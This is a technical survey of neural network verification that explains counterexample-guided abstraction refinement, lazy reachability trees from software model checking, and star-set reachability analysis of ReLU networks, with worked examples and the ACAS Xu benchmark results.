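# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for verifying neural networks, with reachability trees grown leaf by leaf

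## What it means to verify a neural network

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tried. This matters most when a network controls something dangerous. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives data on the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and returns an advisory, either "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

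An exact proof of this kind can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, while an approximate analysis is fast but may raise false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from software verification, starts with the approximate analysis and makes exact only the steps found to have caused a false alarm. Both the long running time and the false alarms come from one simple function inside the network.

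### The network, its inputs and its specification

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, giving y = Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to each entry of y separately. Each entry corresponds to one neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies its activation function. Training determines W and b, which stay fixed during verification.

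The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is active when its y is positive and inactive when its y is negative (at 0, both cases give the same output). The output layer often has no activation.

A verification problem consists of a network, an input set, and a safety specification, which is the set of outputs the network is allowed to produce on those inputs. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) defines a network as safe if its reachable set, the set of all outputs it gives on the input set, lies within the specification. In image classification, the input set typically contains all images whose pixels each differ by at most some small ε from those of a given picture, and the specification is the set of outputs in which the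 correct class has the highest score.

Many tools instead pose verification as a search for a violation of the desired property. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) defines a query as a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q is the negation of the desired property. The tool searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. Such an input is a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

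### An example with four cases

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its hidden layer computes

y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2,

then a1 = ReLU(y1) and a2 = ReLU(y2). The output is o = a1 + a2, and the specification is o ≤ 2.5.

Once the signs of y1 and y2 are fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant 0, so the network computes a single linear formula. The diagonals cut the square of inputs into four quarters, one for each combination of signs.

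| y1 | y2 | Output o | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. The network is safe, with a margin of 0.5.

### Why tests cannot settle the matter

A test runs the network on one input. The square holds infinitely many, so any finite number of passed tests leaves almost all of it unexamined. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) notes that neither testing nor adversarial attacks, which search deliberately for bad inputs, can guarantee the absence of errors. Suppose the specification for the example were o ≤ 1.99. The network would then be unsafe, but only on a sliver along the edge x1 = 1 that covers about a quarter of one percent of the square. A hundred random tests would all miss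 it about 78 percent of the time, and this example has only two inputs, while an image classifier has thousands. A good result at one point also may not carry over to its neighbours, since networks are well known to make errors when an input changes slightly. A bound on how much the output can change between test points would help, but computing one is already a form of verification.

Tests do settle the opposite question. One counter input proves a network unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

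A sound verifier never calls an unsafe network safe. A complete verifier always reaches a correct verdict, given enough time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. Link's thesis starts from two analyses based on star sets, a way of storing sets of vectors. One computes the reachable set exactly and is sound and complete. The other computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable value and possibly some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation fits inside the specification, so does the reachable set, and the network is safe. If it does not fit, the analysis cannot determine whether the network is safe, because the values outside the specification may be unreachable.

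In the yearly competition for verifiers, a correct verdict earns 10 points whether the property holds or not, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the input that causes it. Checking that input can be difficult because most verification algorithms reason about real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic with rounding errors. Earlier competitions therefore accepted violations within a small tolerance, but then one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly violated the relaxed one. Since 2026, only an input that violates the specification with no tolerance can overturn another tool's proof, though the organisers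 concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

### Why exact verification is hard

The case analysis in the example took four cases for two neurons. With n ReLU neurons, there are up to 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about 2 × 10^90 cases. Because the problem is NP-complete, there is almost certainly no cleverer method that avoids the case analysis altogether on every network.

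NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the problem). An NP-complete question is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found such a method. Deciding whether a counter input exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues gave the original proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later found gaps in both halves of the argument and repaired them, so the theorem relies on their version.

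The easier half shows that the question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the counter input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a counter input with reasonably few digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The remaining constraints are then linear, so finding an input that satisfies them is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The missing bound on the digits follows from a standard fact about linear programs.

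For the harder half they translate the problem 3SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a network. A 3SAT formula consists of m clauses, each of which joins three Boolean variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the formula turns into arithmetic:

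- A negation becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with entries z1, z2, z3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − z1 − z2 − z3), which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0.
- The sum of all clause values equals m exactly when every clause is true.

Inputs are real numbers, though, so a value such as 0.4 could satisfy the arithmetic without representing a truth value. The network needs an extra component to rule out such values. The version by Katz and colleagues doesn't do this, because for small tolerances it accepts every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. If an output is defined as unsafe when all these terms are zero and the clause sum is m, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast complete verifier could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

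Verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that it is NP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and one input in [0, 1]. With one neuron per layer the problem is solvable in polynomial time, and its complexity for widths two and three is open. They also show that deciding whether *every* input satisfies the specification is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here the certificate is an input that violates the specification, while no short proof of safety is known to exist in general.

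The exponential running time of verification comes only from the activations, so verification gets easier when fewer ReLUs matter. Without activations, the network is a single affine map and verification becomes a linear program, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. Sälzer and Lange obtain a polynomial-time method when the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant, even for networks of unbounded size.

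### Stable and unstable neurons

Many ReLUs cause no split in practice. Suppose a verifier has established that a neuron's y always lies in an interval [l, u] over the input set under analysis. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its ReLU is the identity. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and its ReLU outputs 0. In either case the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace its ReLU exactly with a linear map. If l < 0 < u, the neuron may be active or inactive depending on the input, and it is unstable. The exponent in the number of cases is therefore the number of unstable neurons, which may be far smaller than the total number of neurons.

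Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input set as well as the weights. In the example, y1 and y2 both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. If the inputs are limited to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], y1 and y2 stay within [0, 1.5], so both neurons are stable and the output is 2·x1.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, first computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest values each term can take. This is fast, but it ignores how the terms depend on each other. For the example's output, it adds a1 in [0, 2] to a2 in [0, 2] and gets an upper bound of 4, although a1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and a2 only at (1, −1). In deeper networks this slack accumulates and makes some stable neurons look unstable. Ehlers therefore tightens the bounds by solving linear programs for each neuron.

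### The triangle relaxation

An unstable neuron leaves two options. An exact step splits the set of values into the part with y ≥ 0 and the part with y ≤ 0 and carries on with both. An approximate step keeps one set and encloses both cases in it. For ReLU the usual enclosure is the one that Ehlers introduced, with a for the neuron's value after activation:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y, a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides are the graph of ReLU on [l, u], and its third side joins the graph's endpoints. The triangle has area −l·u/2, so the enclosure is loosest for neurons whose interval extends far on both sides of zero. Because all three constraints are linear, a verifier that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron can check the whole network against a linear specification with one linear program, whereas the exact method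 may need exponentially many.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side of each triangle is a ≤ y/2 + 1. At the input (1, 0), y1 = y2 = 1 and the network's true output is 2. But the triangles allow a1 = a2 = 1.5, which gives o = 3, a spurious counterexample to o ≤ 2.5.

The triangle is already the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU on a given interval, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best results that enclosures of this kind can give on image classifiers. The smallest disturbance at which an attack fooled the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest that earlier, looser relaxations could certify, and the optimal relaxation improved on these only slightly. The attack may account for part of this gap,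 since it does not always find the smallest disturbance that would fool the network, but comparisons with exact results on some networks also left a substantial gap.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets around this barrier by enclosing a neuron's ReLU together with the affine map in front of it, so that the constraints refer to the neuron's individual inputs as well as to their sum. In the example, since x1 ≤ 1, this gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two yields o ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splitting. The example has only two neurons, however, and in general some looseness remains, because computing the tightest convex enclosure of an entire network is at least as hard as solving the original verification problem.

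Link's approximate analysis uses the plain triangle, but a verifier can instead split on some unstable neurons and enclose the rest. There are 2^k ways to choose which of k unstable neurons to split on, and CEGAR uses false alarms to guide the choice.

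## Counterexample-guided refinement and lazy trees in software verification, 2000–2006

CEGAR comes from model checking, which automatically checks whether any state that a program or circuit can reach violates a specification. A state assigns a value to every variable, and a transition leads from one state to the next. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, much as each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases in a network. Model checkers therefore often work on a smaller, abstract model that treats many states as one.

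### The CEGAR loop

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) groups the states of a system into classes and treats each class as one abstract state. The abstract model has a transition from class A to class B whenever some state in A has a transition to some state in B. The model therefore contains every path of the real system, and usually some extra ones. If no abstract path leads to an error, no real path does either. An abstract path that leads to an error may be spurious.

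The first classes come from the conditions in the system's own description. Two states share a class if none of these conditions distinguishes them. For two variables x and y with values from 0 to 2, and the conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2, the nine pairs of values fall into five classes. After this, the loop runs as follows:

1. Search the abstract model for a path to an error. If there is none, the system is safe.
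2. Replay the path on the real system. If the replay reaches the error, report it as a real violation.
3. If the replay gets stuck, split the class in which it got stuck and return to the search.

The replay tracks a set of states, starting with the initial states in the path's first class. At each step, it computes all successors of the states in the set and keeps those that lie in the path's next class. If the set becomes empty before the end of the path, the path is spurious.

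Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract path through four classes of states, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The replay starts with {1, 2, 3}, continues with {4, 5, 6}, and reaches only state 9 in the third class, which has no transition into the fourth. The abstract model has such a transition only because of state 7, which the system cannot reach along this path. To remove the false alarm, the refinement must put 7 and 9 into different classes, but 8 can go with either. Finding the split that creates the fewest classes is NP-hard in general, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast heuristic, which here puts 9 in its own class and keeps 7 and 8 together.

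Every refinement splits a class, and a class with one state cannot be split further. Since the systems have finitely many states, the loop always ends with a correct verdict for the kinds of specification that Clarke and colleagues consider. When they applied it to a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other model checkers had failed to verify, it found a previously unknown bug.

Clarke et al. (2000) credit the idea of learning from counterexamples to Kurshan's earlier localization reduction, which either keeps a variable in full or lets it take any value. Splitting classes of values allows many degrees of precision in between.

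### A small program with a false alarm

Variables such as integers can give a program an infinite or impractically large number of states. Software model checkers therefore often use predicate abstraction, which records only whether certain statements about the variables, called predicates, are true. According to *The software model checker BLAST* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007), Microsoft's Slam project was the first to apply CEGAR with predicates to software, and it found bugs in device drivers.

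The following program is a simplified version of an example from Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*. It uses a lock, which is free at the start, and two integers, *old* and *new*:

1. Take the lock and set *old* to the value of *new*.
2. Either do nothing, or release the lock and add 1 to *new*.
3. If *new* and *old* differ, return to step 1.
4. Release the lock.

The specification forbids the program from taking a lock it already holds or releasing a lock that is free. The program satisfies it. If step 2 releases the lock, *new* and *old* differ, so the program returns to step 1 and takes the lock again. If step 2 does nothing, they are equal, and the program reaches step 4 still holding the lock.

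Suppose the analysis tracks only whether the lock is free. It follows the path on which step 2 releases the lock. At step 3, the abstract state contains no information about *new* and *old*, so they might be equal and the loop might end. Step 4 would then release a free lock, which is an error.

Henzinger and colleagues check such a path backwards. At each point, they compute the exact condition under which the rest of the path leads to the error and compare it with what the forward search has established.

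| Point on the path | Established by the forward search | Needed to reach the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4 | lock free | lock free |
| Before step 3 | lock free | lock free, *new* = *old* |
| Before step 2 | lock held | lock held, *new* + 1 = *old* |
| Before step 1 | lock free | lock free, *new* + 1 = *new* |

Step 1 sets *old* to *new*, which turns the condition *new* + 1 = *old* into *new* + 1 = *new*. No number satisfies this, so the path is spurious. A theorem prover finds the contradiction, and the tool extracts the predicate *new* = *old* from the proof.

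With this predicate, the analysis succeeds. After step 1, the lock is held and *new* = *old*. If step 2 releases the lock, *new* and *old* differ, so the program can only return to step 1, with the lock free. If step 2 does nothing, the program can only continue to step 4, with the lock held.

### Building and repairing one tree

The loop that Clarke and colleagues describe would now build a new model of the entire program, tracking the new predicate everywhere, and search it from the beginning. Lazy abstraction keeps one structure, which Beyer and colleagues call an abstract reachability tree, and repairs it where necessary. The root represents the start of the program, and each edge represents an instruction or a branch condition. Each node holds a program location and a region, which is a set of states described with the predicates in use at that node. The region contains every state that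 the program can reach along the path from the root, and possibly others.

The search extends the tree one node at a time, usually depth first. When it reaches an error, the backward check moves up the path from the error node. At each node, it intersects the node's region with the set of states from which the rest of the path leads to the error. The pivot is the first node where this intersection is empty, which in the example is the node before step 1. If the intersection is nonempty all the way to the root, the error is real.

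At a pivot, the tool adds the new predicate, deletes the subtree below it, and resumes the search from there. The rest of the tree stays as it is, with its old predicates.

The original program may first run another loop, which takes the lock in some iterations and uses a variable *got_lock* to record whether it has to release it. The search enters this branch after verifying the one that goes straight to the four steps above. The new branch produces its own false alarm, and eliminating it requires the predicate *got_lock* = 0. The tool adds this predicate only in the new branch, so it doesn't have to verify the earlier one again.

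Fewer predicates at a node make the analysis faster. To compute a child node's region, the tool queries a theorem prover separately for each predicate, and the most precise version of this computation takes time exponential in the number of predicates. Henzinger and colleagues tested their tool, Blast, on six C programs, most of them device drivers. A simplified serial driver needed 28 predicates in total but no more than 18 at any one node, because the property depended on two separate branches that needed different predicates. The figures were 9 and 7 for a second driver and 4 and 3 for the locking example, and the other three programs showed no difference. They did not run a version that rebuilds the model each time, so the figures show that precision can stay local but don't measure how much time this saves.

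### Covering

A program with a loop can have infinitely long paths, so a tree that follows all of them would never end. Lazy abstraction stops at a "covered" node, one whose states are all included in other nodes for the same location. Any error reachable from a covered node is also reachable from those other nodes, which the search explores anyway. In the example, the path that releases the lock in step 2 returns to step 1 with the lock free and *new* different from *old*. The node at the start of the loop already includes every state with a free lock, so it covers the node this path reaches, and the search stops there.

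When every remaining leaf is covered or has an empty region, the tree is a proof. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, in *Temporal-Safety Proofs for Systems Code* (2002), use such trees to generate certificates that others can check without repeating the search. For each program location, they take the union of its nodes' regions. Before step 3 of the example, for instance, either the lock is free and *new* ≠ *old*, or it is held and *new* = *old*. The checker only has to confirm that these statements hold at the start, that every instruction preserves them, and that they rule out the error.

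However, refining a node can shrink its region, which may then no longer include the states of a node it used to cover. The algorithm therefore has to reconsider every node it marked as covered after processing the pivot.

Henzinger and colleagues consider keeping the subtree below the pivot instead of deleting it, and correcting only the path to the error. This preserves more of the earlier work but can prevent the algorithm from terminating. In their example, a node covers its own child. Refining the parent removes a false alarm, but the parent then no longer covers the child. The search resumes at the child, which still lacks the new predicate, and runs into the same false alarm one level further down. This repeats forever, whereas deleting the subtree solves the problem at once.

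Even with deletion, the algorithm is guaranteed to terminate only if the program and the predicates meet further conditions. No algorithm can avoid this limitation entirely, because it is undecidable whether some finite set of predicates is enough to prove a given program safe.

### Interpolants, and the cost of being too lazy

McMillan's *Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (2006) does not use predicate abstraction. Every node starts with the label "true", which excludes nothing. If the search reaches an error and a theorem prover shows that the path is infeasible, the tool derives an interpolant from the proof. An interpolant is a sequence of statements for the nodes along the path. It begins with "true" and ends with "false", and each statement, together with the next instruction, implies the one after it. Each statement may mention only variables that matter both before and after that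 point. For the spurious path above, one interpolant is "true" before step 1, *new* = *old* after it, *new* ≠ *old* after step 2, and "false" once the loop ends. The state of the lock doesn't appear, because the contradiction does not depend on it. The tool adds these statements to the labels, making them just strong enough to exclude the error, whereas predicate abstraction may compute regions in more detail than the proof needs.

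McMillan's tool was much faster than Blast on six Windows drivers, but both tools are lazy, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of laziness. A change to Blast, reported in the same paper, provides better evidence. The revised version, which McMillan describes as less lazy, immediately gives each new node all the predicates already found for its program location, instead of adding them only after another false alarm. It was faster than the original Blast on five of the six drivers, and on the largest one the time fell from 8,084 to 324 seconds.

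This does not mean that local precision is a mistake. The earlier version ran with an option that gave each new node the predicates from the whole surrounding function. Because the revised version needed far fewer refinements, it could use only the predicates from the node's own location, which left fewer per node. The two sets of runs also differed in other settings, such as search order, so the speedup has more than one possible cause. Still, a verifier that adds precision only where a false alarm has occurred may have to derive the same fact many times in different parts of the tree.

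### What changes when the program is a network

A network can be treated as a program whose instructions are affine maps and activations. The root of its reachability tree is the input set, and each child is a set that the next operation produces. Lazy abstraction also applies to such a tree. An example is the network from the previous section, with y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and the specification o ≤ 2.5.

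The triangles led to a spurious counterexample with a1 = a2 = 1.5 and o = 3. A backward check exposes it, because the true ReLU gives 1.5 only for y1 = y2 = 1.5, which would require x1 = 1.5, outside the input set. Suppose the verifier now makes the first neuron exact:

- In the branch with y1 ≤ 0, a1 is 0 and the triangle for the second neuron allows at most a2 = 2. The branch is safe without further refinement.
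- In the branch with y1 ≥ 0, the triangle for the second neuron still allows o = 3, at the input (1, 1). The verifier has to split again, after which both halves stay at or below 2.

The verifier treats the second neuron exactly in one branch and approximately in the other, so the tree has three leaves instead of four. Avoiding splits this way should be easier in a network than in a program, where different branches often lead back to the same location. Branches in a network's tree never rejoin, so refining one cannot invalidate what the verifier has established in another.

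Termination is also much simpler for a feedforward network, because it has no loops and every path through its tree has the same fixed number of operations. With n ReLU neurons there are at most 2^n leaves, so refinement must end if each round makes at least one approximate step permanently exact. Covering is therefore unnecessary for termination, though it could still save work. In the example, the pairs (a1, a2) that arise when y1 and y2 are both at least 0 fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The other three sign combinations produce only points on its edges. If more layers followed, a verifier could continue with the triangle alone, but it would first have to establish that the triangle contains the other sets. Such a test can take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

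False alarms also have different causes in programs and networks. A false alarm in a program means that the abstraction lacks a predicate, and the tool has to find a suitable one among infinitely many. In a network, every false alarm comes from a relaxed activation, so the verifier only has to choose which of the approximate steps on the path to the leaf to refine. This choice resembles Kurshan's method more than that of Clarke and colleagues, since an activation is either exact or replaced by its enclosure, with nothing in between unless the verifier has several enclosures available.

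The branches of a program's tree follow the program's own instructions, so a new predicate narrows the regions and often removes branches. In a network, refinement can add branches instead, because an approximate step has one child and an exact step on an unstable neuron has two. Each refinement can therefore double the part of the tree below it, so an unnecessary one wastes a lot of computation. False alarms also appear later in a network. A program's tree can reach an error after a few instructions, but a network's specification concerns only the outputs, so the verifier must apply every layer before it can check a leaf.

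The backward check does not carry over directly either. For a program path, Henzinger and colleagues compute all the states that lead to the error, and an empty intersection refutes the whole path. Doing the same through a layer of ReLUs would bring back the case analysis, because an output of 0 can come from any input that is 0 or less. If k neurons in a set of outputs may be zero or positive, tracing that set backwards can require up to 2^k separate sets of inputs. Link's method instead traces a single point backwards. This takes less computation but refutes only that point, and other points in the same leaf may still violate the specification. Like lazy abstraction, his leaf-by-leaf refinement repairs a tree while it is still growing, but the tree is made of star sets.

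## Full reachability trees from star sets, 2016–2023

Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) and Bak and Duggirala (2017) developed star sets to simulate large linear systems. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) used them for ReLU networks. Its exact analysis builds a full reachability tree, and its approximate analysis follows a single path. Link's thesis starts from both analyses.

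### Stars and affine maps

A star in n dimensions is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a vector with n entries, V is a matrix whose m columns v1, …, vm are the generators, and the predicate P is a list of linear inequalities on m coefficients α1, …, αm. The star contains every vector

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients satisfy P. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written this way. The simplest choice is to put the centre at zero, use the unit vectors as generators and take the polyhedron's own inequalities as P.

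For the example network, the input square has the centre (0, 0), the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate −1 ≤ α1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. The coefficients α1 and α2 therefore equal the inputs x1 and x2.

An affine map turns x = c + Vα into

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The new centre is Wc + b and the new generators are the columns of WV. P stays the same because the map doesn't change a point's coefficients. In the example, the first layer changes the generators to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so y1 = α1 + α2 and y2 = α1 − α2, with both coefficients still between −1 and 1.

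This is the main advantage of stars over storing a polyhedron directly as a list of inequalities on x. Those inequalities describe the old coordinates, so after a map into a space of different dimension, the verifier has to derive new inequalities for the new coordinates. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, notes that no polynomial-time algorithm for this is known. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) had already shown that the exact reachable set of a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, so stars mainly reduced the computation needed to apply an existing idea.

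Cutting a star with the half-space h·x ≤ g adds the inequality (h·V)α ≤ g − h·c to P and leaves c and V unchanged. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes linear maps as updating the generators and case distinctions as updating the constraints. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies P, which a linear program can check.

### The exact step and the full tree

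An exact ReLU step on an unstable neuron j has three parts:

1. Cut the star at yj = 0, which gives one star with yj ≥ 0 and one with yj ≤ 0.
2. Keep the first star unchanged, since ReLU is the identity there.
3. In the second star, replace the jth entry of c and the jth row of V with zeros.

Both stars become children in the tree. If the neuron is stable, one child is enough and no cut is necessary.

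In the example, the step on y1 produces one star with the extra inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and another with α1 + α2 ≤ 0, in which the first coordinate is now 0. The step on y2 splits each of them again at α1 − α2 = 0. After the output layer adds the two coordinates, the tree has four final leaves:

| Inequalities added to P | (a1, a2) | Output o | Range of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (α1 + α2, α1 − α2) | 2·α1 | 0 to 2 |
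| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (α1 + α2, 0) | α1 + α2 | 0 to 2 |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (0, α1 − α2) | α1 − α2 | 0 to 2 |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

To check a leaf against o ≤ 2.5, the verifier adds o > 2.5 to the leaf's predicate and tests whether the resulting set is empty. The set is empty for all four leaves, so the network is safe.

Exact steps never introduce new coefficients, so α1 and α2 are still the inputs when the analysis reaches a leaf. If a leaf violates the specification, its predicate describes the inputs that cause the violation. For the stricter specification o ≤ 1.99, the first leaf gives α1 > 0.995 and its two earlier inequalities, which together cover nearly all of the sliver along the edge x1 = 1. The second and third leaves add tiny pieces at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Tran and colleagues prove that this works for every ReLU network, so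 an exact analysis returns the entire set of counter inputs, whereas most verifiers return only one.

The algorithm pushes all stars through one layer, in parallel if several cores are available, before it starts on the next, and it checks the specification only at the end. In the experiments, building the reachable set took 95 percent of the running time on average. The finished tree can be used to check several specifications on the same input set, but the algorithm builds the whole tree even if the first leaf violates the specification.

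### The approximate step and the single path

An approximate step sets the jth entry of c and the jth row of V to zero, as if the neuron were inactive. It then adds the jth unit vector as a new generator, with a new coefficient that represents the neuron's output aj. Three new inequalities in P keep this coefficient inside the triangle introduced earlier.

In the example, y1 ranges over [−2, 2], so the first step adds a coefficient α3 with

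α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + 1.

The second step adds α4 with

α4 ≥ 0, α4 ≥ α1 − α2, α4 ≤ (α1 − α2)/2 + 1.

The output is o = α3 + α4. Adding the upper limits on α3 and α4 cancels α2 and gives o ≤ α1 + 2 = x1 + 2. The maximum is 3, which occurs at every point of the edge x1 = 1, where the true output is 2. This raises the same false alarm for o ≤ 2.5 as before.

The bound still improves on the 4 from interval arithmetic, because the star keeps a1 and a2 tied to the same α1 and α2.

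Each approximate step has one child, so a tree built only from such steps is a single path with one leaf, however many neurons are unstable. The star grows instead, with N unstable neurons adding N coefficients and 3N inequalities, while a leaf of the exact tree gains at most N inequalities and no coefficients. The approximate analysis therefore solves fewer but larger linear programs than the exact analysis.

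### Finding the bounds

Both kinds of step depend on the bounds l and u of a neuron's input. For neuron j, these are the minimum and maximum of cj + Vjα over all α that satisfy P, where Vj is the jth row of V. Finding each bound requires solving a linear program, which takes more computation in deeper layers as P gains constraints. *NNV* (2020), which describes the MATLAB tool that grew out of this work, presents improved versions of both star algorithms that solve fewer linear programs.

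One way to avoid these linear programs is a zonotope pre-filter. A zonotope is a star whose coefficients vary independently, each within an interval. If the verifier ignores the cuts in P and keeps only the interval limits on the coefficients, it gets a zonotope that contains the star. Finding the zonotope's extreme values takes only additions. For the smaller input set, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], y1 = 0.75 + 0.25·α1 + 0.5·α2 with both coefficients in [−1, 1]. The minimum of y1 is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, so the neuron is stable and the verifier can skip both linear programs.

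If a neuron is stable over the zonotope, it is also stable over the star, because the zonotope contains the star. If the neuron looks unstable over the zonotope, the verifier still has to solve the linear programs. For instance, in the first leaf of the exact tree, o = 2·α1 ranges from 0 to 2, but the zonotope ignores the two cuts and gives −2 to 2. Another ReLU applied to o would therefore look unstable, although it is always active.

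Using the rough bounds as a pre-filter in this way loses no precision, but building the triangles from them does, because a wider interval gives a larger triangle. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on two recurrent networks. Bounds from linear programs proved the most cases, while estimated bounds with a reduced number of coefficients proved the fewest but needed less memory.

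### How large the full tree gets

The exact tree can have 2^N final leaves when N neurons are unstable, and each leaf needs its own check. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) derives the same worst case for a ReLU layer in an image network, where N is the number of pixels in the layer's input.

Actual trees are usually much smaller, because many combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur together. With two inputs, the n neurons of the first layer cut the plane along n straight lines, which create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Fifty neurons therefore create at most 1,276 pieces, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations. Later layers cut each piece again, so the number climbs quickly with depth. The limit also rises with the number of inputs, which is five for an ACAS Xu network and hundreds or more for an image classifier.

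Tran and colleagues (2019) found 421 leaves for one ACAS Xu network and input set. Tran, Choi and colleagues found 471, 500 and 376,352 leaves for three other network-property pairs. All of these networks have 300 ReLU neurons, so network size alone is a poor predictor of tree size.

### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues compared both algorithms with four other methods on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, all of them safe. Two of the four are exact. Reluplex is a solver by Katz and colleagues, and the polyhedron method builds the same sets as the exact star method but stores them as inequalities. The other two are approximate, and Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of them. One uses zonotopes, which enclose the ReLU graph in a parallelogram, and the other uses the abstract domain of the tool DeepPoly, which keeps only one lower side of the enclosure.

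| Method | Proved safe, of 17 | Cores | Time per case in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 | 1 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Polyhedra, exact | 10 | 90 | 233 to 2,759, and seven timeouts at one hour |
| Stars, exact | 17 | 90 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Stars, approximate | 14 | 1 | 5.5 to 14 |
| DeepPoly's domain | 6 | 1 | 5 to 6.5 |
| Zonotopes | 5 | 1 | about 0.1 or less |

The exact star method was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, but the speedup came from running it on 90 cores. In the one case that Tran and colleagues also ran on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star method took 80 seconds. The branches of the tree are independent, so the work divides well among cores, but the number of leaves can still grow exponentially. The comparison with polyhedra is a better test of stars because both methods used the same number of cores,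 and stars were more than 70 times faster.

The approximate star method was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex when each ran on one core. It proved more than twice as many cases as DeepPoly's domain in about the same time. The triangle's extra lower side makes no difference in the small example. Both output weights are positive there, so only the upper sides matter, and all three enclosures give a maximum of 3. In a deeper network with both positive and negative weights, an upper limit on the output also depends on lower limits inside the network.

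The approximate star method left three cases undecided, all concerning the same property, and the exact method decided each in 18 to 77 seconds on 90 cores.

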